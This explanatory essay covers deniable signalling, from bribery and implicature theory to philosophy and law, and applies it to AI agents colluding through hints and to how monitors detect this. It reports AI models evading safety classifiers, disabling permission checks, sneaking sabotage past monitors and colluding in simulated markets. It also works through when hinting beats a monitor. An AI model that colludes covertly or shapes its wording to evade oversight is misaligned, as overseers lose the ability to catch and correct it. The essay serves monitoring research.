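# Plausibly deniable signalling between AI systems, and how monitors can detect it

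## What is deniable signalling, and why does it concern those who monitor AI systems?

Deniable signalling means implying a message so that the intended listener understands it but the speaker can deny it to an overseer. People have long offered bribes and made threats this way. AI systems that write to one another in ordinary language could do the same, and the companies that run them increasingly rely on automated monitors to catch misconduct in what those systems write and do.

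A roadside bribe shows how deniable signalling works. In *The logic of indirect speech* (2008), Pinker, Nowak and Lee imagine that a police officer pulls over a driver for running a red light, and the driver suggests that it might be best to "take care of it here". A corrupt officer recognises an offer of money and accepts. An honest officer also recognises the offer but still writes an ordinary ticket. Some innocent drivers say such things too, so a prosecutor could not prove a bribe beyond reasonable doubt, and a failed arrest could expose the officer to a charge of false arrest.

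For Pinker and colleagues, how direct a remark is depends on how many readings it allows and how many of those amount to a bribe. Offering an officer $50 to be let go is the most direct, asking a leading question is less so, and making a general remark about having learned one's lesson is hardly direct at all. How direct a driver should be depends on how much they would lose from a bribe, a ticket or an arrest, and on how many officers are honest.

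### What is said and what is implied

Most later work on hinting starts from the philosopher Paul Grice's *Logic and Conversation* (1975). It distinguishes what a speaker says, which stays close to the conventional meaning of the words, from what the speaker conveys beyond them, which Grice called implicature. In his example, A asks how a mutual friend, C, is getting on in a new job at a bank. B answers that C likes his colleagues and hasn't been to prison yet. The remark about prison says only that C has not been there, but B uses it to imply something else, perhaps that C is the sort of person who might give in to temptation.

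To explain how A gets from one to the other, Grice starts from the idea that conversation is a joint effort. Each party expects the other to contribute whatever the purpose of the exchange requires at that point, which he calls the Cooperative Principle. More specific rules, the maxims, fall under four headings:

- Quantity: give as much information as the exchange needs, and no more.
- Quality: don't say what you believe to be false or have too little evidence for.
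- Relation: be relevant.
- Manner: be clear, which includes being brief and orderly and avoiding obscurity and ambiguity.

Grice saw these as rules of sensible cooperation in general. Someone mending a car who needs four screws expects a helper to hand over four, rather than two or six.

The listener's reasoning about the bank then runs as follows:

1. B's remark about prison looks irrelevant, yet B shows no sign of refusing to cooperate.
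2. The remark would be relevant if B thought C potentially dishonest.
3. B knows that A can see this, and has done nothing to stop A from thinking it.
4. So B has implicated that C is potentially dishonest.

The officer can reason about the driver in the same way. If a driver who is about to get a ticket talks of settling things on the spot, he must have an alternative to the ticket in mind. He has little to offer at the roadside except money, and he knows the officer can see that.

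This reasoning uses the context and the listener's background knowledge as well as the words and the maxims. Both parties must have all of this available, and each must assume that the other does. Linguists call what the parties mutually take for granted their common ground. *Evaluating Communicative Belief Updates in Large Language Models* (Spinoso-Di Piano, Dankers and colleagues, 2026) turns the idea into a formula. G(b | c, u) is how strongly the participants mutually hold a belief b, on a scale from 0 to 1, given a context c and a remark u. The remark implicates b when it makes b more probable than its negation: G(b | c, u) > G(not-b | c, u). In the paper's example, Bo offers to help, and Aya replies that Cai was looking for someone to buy drinks. The belief that Bo should buy the drinks then enters the common ground, although nobody has stated it.

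Grice's theory has well-known problems, and two of them bear on monitoring. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Implicature* entry points out that many conversations take place between adversaries, who still imply things even though it would be foolish to presume they are cooperative. If a defendant is asked whether he was in the bank on the day of the robbery and answers that he took his mother to the hospital that day, he implies that he was not at the bank, whether or not he hopes to mislead the jury. So a monitor can look for implied meanings without assuming that the agents it watches are helpful or honest.

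The other problem is that Grice's recipe yields too many implied meanings. Listeners commonly infer from "Some athletes smoke" that not all athletes do, supposedly because the speaker would otherwise have made the stronger statement. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that, by the same reasoning, the speaker should also be denying that several athletes smoke, and hardly anyone means that. A monitor that applied the recipe mechanically would find many hints that nobody intended. Even a real hint may be vague. Grice allowed that several explanations can fit a remark equally well, and that the list of them may be open-ended. An overseer may therefore be sure that a speaker was hinting at something but unable to say what.

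### Taking it back

Speakers can also cancel an implicature. Suppose a driver says she is low on petrol and a passer-by tells her there is a station around the corner. He implicates that the station is open, but he can cancel this by adding that he doesn't know whether it is. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Paul Grice* (2005) entry contrasts this with what a sentence logically implies, which no speaker can cancel without self-contradiction.

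This makes an implicature deniable. The driver at the roadside can explain that he only wanted to pay the fine on the spot, which is consistent with everything he has said but would not be if he had explicitly offered a $50 bribe. A speaker has deniability, in the sense that matters here, when her audience is not entitled to act as if she had communicated the message. Being able to cancel the implicature without contradiction helps, but a consistent denial can still be unbelievable.

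A listener may still believe a hint after the speaker cancels it. Spinoso-Di Piano and colleagues count an implicature as cancelled if a later remark makes the implied belief less probable than before, even if the listener doesn't abandon it. They recruited 90 people to rate how likely the implied beliefs were in a set of 271 examples, and the ratings generally fell when the raters also saw a cancelling remark. The examples were everyday exchanges in which nobody had a reason to distrust that remark. But if a driver takes back a hint to a corrupt officer because the officer's colleague has walked up, the officer has good reason to distrust the retraction and will probably go on believing the hint.

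### Who monitors AI agents, and what they can see

A monitor here is a person, program or model that examines an AI system's messages, actions or internal states for misconduct. The largest developers now run automated monitors over much of what their agents do. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026), published with the model GPT-6 Astra, describes universal monitoring of full trajectories within the company. A trajectory is the record of a task from start to finish, and here it includes the chain of thought, which is the working notes a model writes before it answers. OpenAI also monitors all of Astra's tool-using work for outside customers. Anthropic monitors the internal use of its model Mythos 5.1 and found that, in fewer than 0.01% of monitored completions, the model worked around safety classifiers or launched subordinate agents with permission checks switched off.

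Monitoring is still necessary despite testing before release. In a review of cybersecurity incidents involving its models, Anthropic acknowledged that its pre-release audits had given no sign of misalignment as severe as what later came to light.

Monitors differ in timing and, even more, in what they can see. A risk document that Anthropic issued in April 2026 distinguishes asynchronous monitoring, which reviews behaviour after the fact, from interventions that block an action. A filter that reads one message at a time has almost none of the context that an implied meaning depends on. A monitor with the whole transcript has far more, and one that also records actions can check whether a listener did something after an apparently idle remark.

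Another kind of monitor looks inside the model. Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) explains that a model turns the words it receives into long lists of numbers, called activations, before it produces words again. Researchers can train a small classifier, called an activation probe, on these numbers to detect signs of misconduct that the text may not show. Anthropic has also built a tool that translates activations into readable text.

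Monitors have some reason to want more evidence than the text a model writes. OpenAI found Astra less likely than its predecessor to put incriminating information in its chain of thought, and when testers instructed it to evade monitoring, it sometimes got sabotage past the company's internal monitors. OpenAI saw no evidence that Astra hid reasoning in unrelated text. These tests involved a single model and its overseer, so they don't show how well two agents could hint to each other.

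### Four ways for agents to coordinate

Collusion means that two or more agents cooperate towards an end that their overseer has not approved. Denamganaï (2026), in *Detecting Covert Collusion between AI Agents through Partner-Outsider Positive Listening*, divides it into open agreement, a private channel hidden in the form of messages, and shared incentives. Denamganaï's test leaves out messages that work through their meaning, which is where deniable signalling belongs. Adding them gives four ways to coordinate:

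- Agents can agree openly, for example on a price. A monitor that reads their messages can catch this.
- They can hide a code in the wording of innocent-looking messages, which is a form of steganography. If the code is secure, no monitor that reads only the messages can do better than chance, but a paraphrase that keeps the meaning and changes the wording should destroy it.
- They can imply what they want. Here the choice of what to say carries the message, and paraphrasing leaves it largely intact. Grice had already observed that another way of saying the same thing will usually carry the same implicature.
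- They can coordinate with no message at all. In one version of Denamganaï's simulated market, two sellers had a joint reward and sent only neutral messages. Reading those messages more closely would not help, because they contain nothing to find.

Implied messages come in two kinds, which pose quite different problems. The driver's remark is a public hint, which any competent reader who knows the situation can work out. Grice also describes two adults talking in front of a child, one of whom is deliberately obscure, hoping the other will understand but the child won't. If the adults rely on something only they know, the remark is a private hint, and an adult stranger would understand it no better than the child.

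AI agents can also share private background of this sort, such as an instruction or a memory that the overseer has not seen. A researcher can test how much it matters by comparing the listener with an outsider, an equally capable agent that lacks this background. Denamganaï uses a fresh copy of the listener's model, which sees the public history of the conversation but not the listener's private instructions and notes. If a hint relies only on public information, the outsider should understand it as well as the listener does, and the monitor's difficulty, like the honest officer's, is proving what the hint meant. If the hint relies on private background, the monitor may not notice it at all, and a more capable monitor will not necessarily do better unless it can learn what the two agents know.

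### How to score a monitor

Most monitors score each case, and somebody has to decide how high a score must be to trigger a flag. The detection rate, or recall, is the share of guilty cases that the monitor flags, and the false-alarm rate is the share of innocent cases that it flags. Suppose a monitor scores nine transcripts from 0 to 10. The four guilty ones get 9, 8, 6 and 3, and the five innocent ones get 7, 5, 4, 2 and 1. If the monitor flags every score of 6 or more, it catches three of the four guilty transcripts and wrongly flags one of the five innocent ones, for a detection rate of 75% and a false-alarm rate of 20%. Raising the threshold to 8 removes the false alarm but lowers the detection rate to 50%.

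AUROC (the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve) is the chance that a randomly chosen guilty case scores higher than a randomly chosen innocent one, so it doesn't require a fixed threshold. A value of 0.5 is no better than guessing, and 1 is perfect. The nine transcripts make 20 pairs of one guilty and one innocent case, and the guilty case scores higher in 16 of them, which gives an AUROC of 0.8.

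A monitor's detection rate and false-alarm rate are each nearly worthless without the other. In Denamganaï's experiment, a monitor that read only one seller's messages reported no collusion in any of the 50 markets, so it raised no false alarms but also detected nothing. A monitor that read every seller's messages flagged nine of the ten markets in which nobody was colluding.

Outside the laboratory, the detection rate is much harder to measure because nobody knows how much misconduct there was. The trade news site SecurityBrief New Zealand reported that OpenAI's monitor covered tens of millions of internal coding trajectories in five months and raised about 1,000 moderate-severity alerts, many of them prompted by the company's own staff testing the system. False alarms at that level therefore affected at most about one trajectory in ten thousand. The monitor also caught everything that employees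 had separately reported, but that check covers only misconduct that a person noticed and thought worth reporting, and people are unlikely to notice a well-disguised hint.

High scores on simulated collusion should be read with similar care. *Beyond the Transcript* (2026) describes a monitor that combines agents' internal states with their public actions in an auction. The monitor reached an AUROC of 0.993 when all the agents ran on the same model and 0.854 when they ran on different ones. At 0.854, a random innocent case would score higher than a random guilty one about one time in seven. The guilty cases were a mix of collusion in text and collusion through a fixed code in the agents' internal states, so neither number measures how well the monitor detects hints.

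## When does a speaker gain by hinting instead of speaking openly?

Hinting is unreliable because the listener may miss the hint, or catch it and not dare to act on it. If a driver who wants to bribe his way out of a ticket cared only about being understood, he would do better to name a sum. Pinker and colleagues built a small mathematical model to find out when he should hint anyway. In the model, the driver chooses the remark that would leave him best off on average.

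### What a remark costs the driver

The driver doesn't know whether the officer is honest. His expected cost depends on:

- q, the share of officers who are honest
- c0, c1 and c2, the costs of a bribe, a ticket and an arrest for bribery
- d, the directness of his remark, from 0 (saying nothing) to 1 (openly offering money)
- Lc(d), the probability that a corrupt officer takes the remark for a bribe and accepts it
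- Lh(d), the probability that an honest officer takes the remark for a bribe and arrests him

The bribery model assumes that a ticket costs the driver more than a bribe, since otherwise bribery would never pay, and that an arrest costs more than a ticket, since otherwise bribery would always pay. A more direct offer makes a corrupt officer more likely to accept and an honest one more likely to arrest the driver. *Rationales for Indirect Speech* (Lee and Pinker, 2010) develops this model into the theory of the strategic speaker. It treats a remark as more direct when fewer steps of reasoning separate its literal words from its intended meaning.

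An honest officer either arrests the driver, which costs him c2, or writes the ticket, which costs him c1. A corrupt officer either accepts the bribe, which costs him c0, or writes the ticket. Weighting each outcome by its probability gives the driver's expected cost, y:

y = q[c2 Lh(d) + c1(1 − Lh(d))] + (1 − q)[c0 Lc(d) + c1(1 − Lc(d))]

Suppose the bribe is $50, the ticket is $150, an arrest costs $2,000, and 70% of officers are honest. If the driver says nothing, he pays $150 whether or not the officer is honest. If he openly offers money, he has a 70% chance of losing $2,000 and a 30% chance of paying only $50, for an average cost of $1,415. A hint can cost him less on average than either option only if honest and corrupt officers respond to it differently enough.

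### Why a hint fails if both kinds of officer respond alike

Imagine that honest and corrupt officers are equally likely to act on any given remark, and call that probability p. The formula then simplifies to:

y = c1 + p[q(c2 − c1) − (1 − q)(c1 − c0)]

Here q(c2 − c1) is the extra cost of an arrest over a ticket, weighted by the chance of meeting an honest officer, and (1 − q)(c1 − c0) is the saving from paying a bribe instead of a ticket, weighted by the chance of meeting a corrupt one. The driver's best choice is never a remark somewhere between silence and a plain offer. If the extra cost is larger than the saving, every increase in p makes him worse off, and he should say nothing. If the saving is larger, every increase helps, and he should make his offer as plain as he can.

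The extra cost and the saving are equal when the share of honest officers is (c1 − c0)/(c2 − c0), which in the example is 100/1,950, or about 5%. With 70% of officers honest, y = 150 + 1,265p, so a remark that either kind of officer would act on half the time costs about $780, much less than an open bribe but much more than silence.

Hinting pays only if honest and corrupt officers react differently to the same words. Pinker and colleagues show this for responses that rise linearly with directness. A curved response wouldn't make hinting pay either if both kinds of officer shared it, because the cost would still only rise, or only fall, as p increased.

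### How different thresholds make hinting pay

Lee and Pinker suppose that a corrupt officer accepts once he is 80% sure that the driver is offering a bribe, while an honest one makes an arrest only when he is 99% sure. The driver should then pick a remark that leaves the officer somewhere in between, say 90% sure. Both kinds of officer understand him equally well, but only the corrupt one acts on it. The costs in the example are then as follows:

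| What the driver does | Cost if the officer is corrupt | Cost if the officer is honest | Average cost if 70% are honest |
|---|---|---|---|
| Says nothing | $150 | $150 | $150 |
| Hints | $50 | $150 | $120 |
| Openly offers money | $50 | $2,000 | $1,415 |

Compared with silence, the hint saves $100 if the officer is corrupt and costs nothing extra if he is honest. Hinting is therefore better than silence as long as some officers are corrupt, though the average saving shrinks as they become rarer.

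Hinting stops helping the driver if the honest officer's threshold for an arrest falls far enough. If the driver's remark leaves the officer 90% sure, he is still safe from arrest at a threshold of 95%, but not at 85%. He then has to find a vaguer remark that still makes a corrupt officer 80% sure. Once the honest officer's threshold has also fallen to 80%, no such remark exists, because anything direct enough for a corrupt officer to accept is direct enough for an honest one to make an arrest. The hint then costs $1,415, the same as an open bribe, so the driver should keep quiet.

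Real officers are unlikely to have such sharp cut-offs. Pinker and colleagues point out that a hint can still be the best choice when officers become gradually more likely to respond as drivers speak more directly, provided that over a fair range of directness corrupt officers are more likely to accept a bribe than honest ones are to make an arrest. If corrupt officers accept every hint and honest officers arrest a fraction a of the drivers who hint to them, a hint costs 120 + 1,295a dollars on average. This exceeds the $150 cost of silence once a is above about 2.3%, so honest officers would need to arrest only about one hinting driver in 40 to make hinting worse than silence. If just 10% of officers were honest, however, they would have to arrest nearly half of the drivers who hinted to them.

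### Why the honest officer holds back

The case for hinting thus depends on the honest officer's reluctance to act when some innocent drivers make the same remarks. Suppose 50 drivers use a remark to offer a bribe and another 10 use it innocently. An officer who hears it can be only about 83% sure that he is being offered a bribe. That is enough for Lee and Pinker's corrupt officer to act, but far too little for their honest one. The honest officer could be 99% sure only if at most one driver used the remark innocently for every 99 who used it to offer a bribe.

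An honest officer demands so much certainty because the police department may have to pay punitive damages for a false arrest. Lee and Pinker add the paperwork and the doubtful prospects of a prosecution as further reasons. A 99% threshold would make sense for an officer who lost 99 times as much from a false arrest as he gained from a successful one.

A corrupt officer also weighs factors such as the size of the bribe, the chance that the driver is part of a sting, and the penalty for taking bribes. Pinker and colleagues think these are unlikely to make him respond exactly as an honest officer does. But he may not be more willing than the honest officer to act on a hint. If the police ran frequent stings, he might turn down both hints and open offers, and the driver would gain nothing from either.

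### Do people hint for these reasons?

Lee and Pinker asked Harvard students to imagine a road trip through a fictitious former Soviet republic where corruption was rampant. A police officer stopped them in each of eight counties. They knew what share of the local officers were honest and how much a bribe, a ticket and a penalty for attempted bribery would cost. They then divided 100 points among four remarks, from a very vague one to an open offer of money, according to how much they liked each.

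The students favoured vaguer remarks when more of the officers were honest. The students were also more direct when a ticket cost 90% as much as the penalty for bribery than when it cost 20% as much. Both results fit the theory, and fit it better with gradual responses than with sharp thresholds. With sharp thresholds, the same hint is best for any mixture of honest and corrupt officers, but with gradual responses, a hint carries some risk of arrest, which matters more as honest officers become more common.

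The students also estimated how officers would react to each remark. For all three remarks short of an open offer, they thought an honest officer was less likely to make an arrest than a corrupt officer was to accept the bribe. Lee and Pinker had written that the absence of this difference would falsify the theory. The sample was small, because only 26 of the 51 students who signed up finished, and the researchers dropped three of those for repeatedly giving the same stereotyped answer. The study also measured what people expect of police officers, and real officers may behave differently.

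*What happens in vagueness* (Massenkoff, DeScioli and colleagues, 2025) describes an economic game in which a schemer could actually collude with an accomplice to take a third party's money. Schemers chose vague messages more often when a "cop" was watching, and these messages usually persuaded the accomplice to join in. In a second experiment, schemers wrote their own messages, which were also vaguer when the cop was watching and still recruited accomplices effectively.

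These experiments resemble the situation of monitored AI agents more closely than the roadside bribe does. The driver hints because the listener may himself be an enforcer, whereas a separate enforcer watches the schemer and the accomplice. The pair's success also suggests that an overseer can't rely on vague messages to confuse the accomplice. But the game gave the players an obvious scheme to refer to, and a vague message might work less well when the listener has many possible plans to choose from.

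People may hint merely to be polite. According to the politeness theory of linguists Penelope Brown and Stephen Levinson, speakers become less direct as a request imposes more on the listener, and as the listener becomes more powerful or less familiar. Lee and Pinker tested the theory with 114 people online, who read stories about a favour, a bribe, a threat and a sexual proposition and chose what the speaker would probably say. The study used eight versions of the favour, some very awkward to ask for.

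In every version of the favour, participants most often chose a deferential but explicit request, and only 21% to 34% chose a hint. For the bribe, 58% chose a hint, for the threat 86%, and for the sexual proposition 91%. Participants didn't generally rate these three situations as more imposing than the most awkward version of the favour, or the people in them as further apart in power or familiarity. Lee and Pinker attribute the difference to uncertainty about the listener. Someone asking a busy colleague for help knows that the request will be a nuisance, while someone making a sexual proposition doesn't know whether it will be welcome or cause serious offence.

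The bribe fits this explanation least well, since 42% of participants expected the driver to be explicit. They didn't know what share of officers were honest or how bad an arrest would be, so they may have pictured a situation in which an open offer was worth the risk.

### Hinting when nobody will be punished

People also hint when they face no legal risk. A magazine once sent a writer to bribe his way into fashionable restaurants without a reservation. He wouldn't have gone to prison for slipping money to a head waiter, but he dreaded the task and always made his offers indirectly.

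To explain this, Pinker and colleagues draw on the anthropologist Alan Fiske's theory that people follow different rules in a few distinct kinds of relationship. Close friends share freely, a superior can expect deference, and trading partners exchange favours of equal value. An offer that belongs to the wrong kind of relationship causes awkwardness or anger. A head waiter decides who sits where, so a diner who offers him cash is treating an authority as a trading partner. The same model of the speaker's risks applies, but the penalty is embarrassment instead of arrest.

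The imaginary road trip gave some evidence of such a cost. When none of the officers were honest, an open offer carried no risk of punishment, but many students still gave points to vaguer remarks. Lee and Pinker suggest that the students were reluctant to insult an authority figure, even one they knew to be corrupt. In a separate test, 83 people judged how a woman would respond to a colleague's sexual proposition if she was attracted to him and if she wasn't. For each indirect proposition, they thought she would be more likely to accept if she was attracted to him than to rebuff and shun him if she wasn't. The gap between thresholds that the model requires can therefore exist, at least in people's expectations, without any courts or fines.

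A hint can be useful even when it fools nobody. Lee and Pinker gave 31 students four versions of a driver's bribe to an officer. All but one said the officer would be 100% certain of what the open offer meant, and the typical answer for the most thinly veiled hint was 99%. This tiny difference may matter a great deal to the driver and the officer, because an open offer forces the officer to either accept it or respond to an insult. If the driver only hints, both can carry on as though nothing had happened.

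The students also estimated what the driver and the officer would think about each other's thoughts. An officer may be sure that he has heard a hint but less sure that the driver knows he understood it. Each further layer adds doubt. If someone is 90% sure of each step, given that all the earlier steps hold, his confidence after four steps is 0.9⁴, or about 66%. The students' estimates fell in this way for the hints but stayed near 100% for the open offer. A hint can thus keep both parties from openly acknowledging a proposal, even when each has understood it.

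Lee and Pinker also expected hints to lose clarity as people passed them on, which would protect a speaker from gossip. But in the imaginary case of the sexual proposition, the students thought that a friend who merely heard about it would be more certain of the man's intention than the woman who had been there.

### Vague speech is not always a sign of collusion

Speakers may also be vague to influence a listener who is not their accomplice. *Numbers Tell, Words Sell* (Thaler, Toma and Wang, 2025) reports two experiments in which people had to communicate an estimate either as a number or in ordinary language. Members of the public reported the probabilities of abstract events, and academic researchers reported findings to policymakers. An incentive to persuade made participants 25 to 29 percentage points more likely to use words, which they slanted more than numbers.

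*Intentional Vagueness* (Blume and Board, 2008) presents a mathematical model of a language in which the same message isn't always interpreted the same way. Speakers in the model often choose to be less precise than the language allows, and in its stable outcomes they are vaguer when their interests conflict more with the listener's. Vague wording may therefore reflect conflicting interests as easily as cooperation, so it isn't evidence that two parties are working together.

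Vagueness also lets a speaker wait for the audience's reaction before settling on a meaning. *Manipulative underspecification* (2025), a philosophy paper, describes speakers who do this by leaving several readings open. The cost model treats the driver's remark as a single choice, but Pinker and colleagues allow for a similar process in which the driver gradually becomes more direct while watching how the officer reacts. A monitor that scores each message separately could miss this gradual change.

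### What carries over to AI agents

Pinker and colleagues were writing about people, so applying their model to AI agents takes some extrapolation. The arithmetic applies to any system that tends to choose words that reduce some penalty, whether or not the system feels anything, and training could produce such a system. If developers reduce a model's reward whenever a monitor flags its messages, training will favour wording that the monitor doesn't flag. The lost reward then corresponds to the arrest. An agent might also avoid detection because it works out that its operators would otherwise stop it from finishing a task.

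Without some such penalty, the reason to hint disappears. If an arrest cost the driver only $150, the same as the ticket, an open offer would cost him $120 on average, as much as a hint. Similarly, agents that collude openly in a test where detection has no consequences might become less direct once detection has consequences. Such a test could show that they are willing to collude, but it would be weak evidence of how they would collude under threat of a penalty.

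AI agents may also face less uncertainty about their listeners. An agent writing to a copy of itself could predict the reply much better than a driver can predict whether a strange officer is honest. It would still have a reason to hint if a monitor read the conversation. Suppose the listener is certain to accept, and the monitor catches every open offer but only a fraction a of hints. With the driver's costs, a hint costs 2,000a + 50(1 − a) dollars on average, which is less than the cost of silence if the monitor catches fewer than about 5% of hints. But to take advantage of this, an agent would need a rough estimate of how often the monitor catches hints, and it may have little evidence for one.

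Like the honest officer, a monitor has reason to be cautious when false alarms cause problems, such as taking up staff time or interrupting useful work. But a monitor can respond with something milder than an arrest, such as asking for a second opinion, so it can act on less than 99% certainty. Developers can also examine large numbers of ordinary conversations to see how often innocent agents write similar things, whereas the police have no comparable record of what innocent drivers say at the roadside.

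Embarrassment is the part of the theory least certain to apply to AI systems. An AI agent has no obvious social standing to protect from another agent, but language models learn from text written by people, and they may reproduce polite indirectness where it serves no purpose. This would give monitors more innocent hints to sort through. A person who is 99% sure of an insinuation may let it pass, to preserve a friendship or avoid a scene, because the speaker hasn't quite said it. An automated monitor has no such need, and developers can set it to raise an alarm at 99% certainty just as it would at 100%.

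## What makes a message deniable?

An honest police officer can be almost sure that a driver has offered a bribe and still not make an arrest. This restraint is an assumption of the cost model of hinting, and philosophers disagree about what explains it. Some attribute it to doubt about what the driver meant, and others to rules about what people may openly acknowledge. The difference matters for monitoring because better evidence can remove the restraint only if doubt causes it.

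### A denial the listener can believe

On the simplest account, a speaker has deniability if the listener would find her denial plausible. This fits the roadside bribe, since a driver who says he only wanted to pay his fine on the spot could be telling the truth.

In *Non-Epistemic Deniability*, the philosopher Berstler discusses a white estate agent who is showing a Black couple houses in a wealthy suburb. She suggests that they might be more comfortable in a neighbouring town, which is historically Black. The man asks whether she is saying this because they are Black, and she insists that their race has nothing to do with it. He finds her denial outrageous. Yet she seems better protected than if she had said openly what she meant, so her protection can't come from the plausibility of her excuse.

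### What the listener is entitled to act on

As Berstler presents their view, the philosophers Alexander Dinges and Julia Zakkou start from the idea that people should act only on what they know. A speaker has deniability if the listener would no longer know that she meant the message once she denied it. On this view, the estate agent is protected because her client can think her denial is very unlikely to be true without knowing that it is false. He therefore isn't entitled to lodge a discrimination complaint, or even to resent her in private.

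The final version of their account no longer requires knowledge, and it ties deniability to a particular listener and a particular action. A speaker has deniability if, after a denial, the listener's evidence would not justify that action. An officer who is 83% sure of a bribe might be justified in sternly warning the driver but not in arresting him. The driver would then have deniability with respect to the arrest but not the warning.

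A driver's words can remain deniable even if the officer is 99% certain what he meant. *The Puzzle of Plausible Deniability* (Peet, 2024) compares her position to a well-known puzzle about evidence. A thousand people attend a rodeo, but only ten have bought tickets. Any given spectator is 99% likely to have gatecrashed, yet most people think it would be wrong to convict him on that basis, because he could easily be one of the ten who paid. Similarly, a few drivers really do think they can pay a speeding fine at the roadside, and an officer who knows nothing about this driver can't rule out that he is one of them. If she knew that he knew how fines are paid, the same words would no longer be deniable.

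Dinges and Zakkou allow that the officer may know what the driver meant until he denies it. Peet replies that the officer already expects a denial, because guilty and innocent drivers would both give one. In the earlier example, 50 of 60 drivers were offering a bribe. If all 60 would deny it, the officer is 83% sure that a driver was offering one, both before and after he denies it.

Peet also imagines a nervous man who hints that a friend is seeing someone but would stammer so badly when challenged that he would give himself away. The man has no deniability on Dinges and Zakkou's account. Peet thinks the man has deniability but would lose it by denying the hint badly. Dinges and Zakkou could revise their account to require only that a competent denial would work, but Peet expects further counterexamples to any such change.

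On Peet's view, deniability means that the listener never knew what the speaker meant. Dinges and Zakkou reject views of this kind because, if speakers very often have deniability, it follows that people very often don't know what others have told them. Peet argues that this conclusion is avoidable. Either way, the point about expected denials applies to monitoring, since asking an agent what it meant reveals little if guilty and innocent agents would give the same answer.

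### What everyone knows and nobody may mention

Berstler argues that a speaker can have deniability even when everyone knows what she meant. The speaker has it if a norm forbids the listener from responding in a way she wants to avoid, and if speaking indirectly is a good way to get that protection. Dinges and Zakkou take the norm to be about evidence, but Berstler thinks it can also be social.

Some groups keep their official conversation courteous but tolerate hostility as long as it stays indirect. Berstler calls this two-tracking. For example, at a faculty meeting, Lucy glares at her rival Michael and says she knows that nobody would ever dream of breaching confidentiality. Everyone understands that she is accusing him of having done so. Michael could have answered an open accusation openly, but he can't say that this one hurts him, because the norm forbids him to treat an indirect insult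 as official. In MIT News' *Why bother with plausible deniability?*, Berstler compares the arrangement to the Cold War, in which rivals fought proxy battles to avoid a nuclear exchange.

Open secrets can also protect a speaker. In another of Berstler's examples, everyone in an office knows that Mark and Coraline are having an affair, but nobody may acknowledge it. When Mark asks how the staff could get on better, Alejandro mutters that the office needs fewer extracurricular activities. Mark can't object without showing that he assumes everyone knows about the affair, so the norm against acknowledging it, which usually protects Mark, protects Alejandro here.

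Dinges and Zakkou would call some of these speakers untouchable, meaning that acting against them would be unwise. For example, Michael might keep quiet because Lucy controls a grant he needs. Berstler agrees that this isn't deniability, but points out that being untouchable has no systematic link to speaking indirectly. Lucy's control of the grant could protect her just as well if she insulted Michael openly, so it wouldn't explain why she hints.

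Berstler's argument relies on hypotheses about which norms groups have, and she offers no experiments to confirm them. Social norms also do little to explain the roadside bribe. As Peet observes, the officer would lose nothing socially or emotionally by holding the driver responsible, and might even gain a reputation for integrity. Berstler can accept this, because she thinks deniability sometimes comes from doubt and sometimes from social norms.

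### When a denial fails

Camp argues in *Just saying, just kidding* that a speaker keeps deniability as long as her words have at least one other reasonable reading. A listener must be able to reach this reading from the words and the conversation so far by making different background assumptions, and it must make the remark at least minimally cooperative. When challenged, the speaker pretends that those other assumptions applied. The listener knows she is pretending but may find this hard to prove to anyone else.

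The former FBI director James Comey had this difficulty when he testified before a Senate committee. He said that President Trump had discussed the former adviser Michael Flynn with him and told him, "I hope you can let this go." Comey said he took this as a direction. Senator James Risch replied that the words were not an order, and Comey accepted this. Comey could justify his interpretation only by pointing to the circumstances, such as the subject, the speaker and the fact that the two men were alone.

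Camp thinks a speaker loses deniability when no reasonable innocent reading is left, or when every reasonable reading commits her to the same objectionable thing. An overseer who is sure that a hint was improper therefore doesn't need to establish exactly what it meant. In one American case, a court held activists liable for publishing "wanted"-style posters that named doctors who performed abortions, with a key explaining that a crossed-out name meant a fatality. The posters contained no explicit threat, but several abortion providers had been murdered in the previous three years, and people had come to understand posters in this format as death threats.

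Some of Camp's own examples are harder to explain by the existence of another reading, because the speakers got away with denials that were hardly reasonable. Camp notes that listeners often just roll their eyes and let such remarks go. Berstler's social norms seem to explain these cases better. Berstler reads Camp as tracing deniability to the nature of speech, since a speaker can change what a listener believes without the commitment of an open statement. Berstler herself traces it to norms outside language, which AI agents and their monitors may not share.

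Someone who hints at a message may not have planned how to deny it, Monaco argues in *Insinuations, Indirect Speech Acts, and Deniability*. In one example, two boys who like to talk like film spies agree, in veiled terms, to beat up a classmate. They think they are alone, but one boy's mother overhears, and her son quickly invents an innocent meaning. Monaco also describes mafia members who speak indirectly out of habit, even when they believe nobody is listening. For Monaco, it is enough that the speaker would deny the message if an uncooperative listener challenged it.

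An AI agent might pick up a similar habit in training, so a monitor shouldn't need evidence that the agent was trying to evade detection. But being ready to deny something doesn't mean the denial will succeed. Monaco's argument is about what counts as an insinuation, so the other accounts are still needed to explain why some denials work.

### Deniability created by a legal rule

American courts often hold people responsible for what they imply. Camp notes that the parties to a bribe can be guilty even if their agreement was entirely implicit, so a driver who hints at a bribe is protected mainly because bribery is hard to prove. But the U.S. Supreme Court held in *Bronston v. United States* (1973) that a witness does not commit perjury by giving a literally true answer that implies something false.

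Samuel Bronston, a film producer, testified at a bankruptcy hearing in 1966. A lawyer asked whether he had any Swiss bank accounts, and he truthfully said no. The lawyer then asked whether he had ever had one, and he replied that his company had held an account in Zurich for about six months. This was also true, but it implied that he had never had a personal account, when he had kept one in Geneva for nearly five years. A jury convicted him of perjury, and the Supreme Court unanimously reversed the conviction.

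Chief Justice Burger wrote that it made no difference whether Bronston had intended to mislead. The perjury statute covers witnesses who state something they don't believe, but not those who only imply it. Burger reasoned that the lawyer should have noticed the evasion and could have exposed it with one more question. He contrasted this with fraud, where the law more readily punishes misleading selections of true statements because the speaker usually chooses what to disclose. In court, the lawyers and the judge largely make that choice.

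Berstler treats Bronston's protection as a form of deniability that doesn't depend on doubt about what Bronston meant to convey. Even conclusive proof of his meaning would not have made his answer perjury. Dinges and Zakkou's account of evidence doesn't cover this form of deniability, though Berstler notes that they also briefly accept a kind of legal deniability.

Whether a true but misleading statement breaks a rule depends on how the rule is written. Patrick Thompson had borrowed $219,000 from a bank in three loans, but when he disputed his bill, he said he had borrowed $110,000, the amount of the first loan. In *Thompson v. United States* (2025), the U.S. Supreme Court held that the law he was accused of breaking prohibits false statements but not misleading ones that are true. The court noted that many other statutes prohibit both. It also agreed that context helps determine whether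 a statement is false. Thompson conceded that his statement would have been false if he had made it in reply to someone asking whether he had borrowed $269,000, the amount on his bill including interest.

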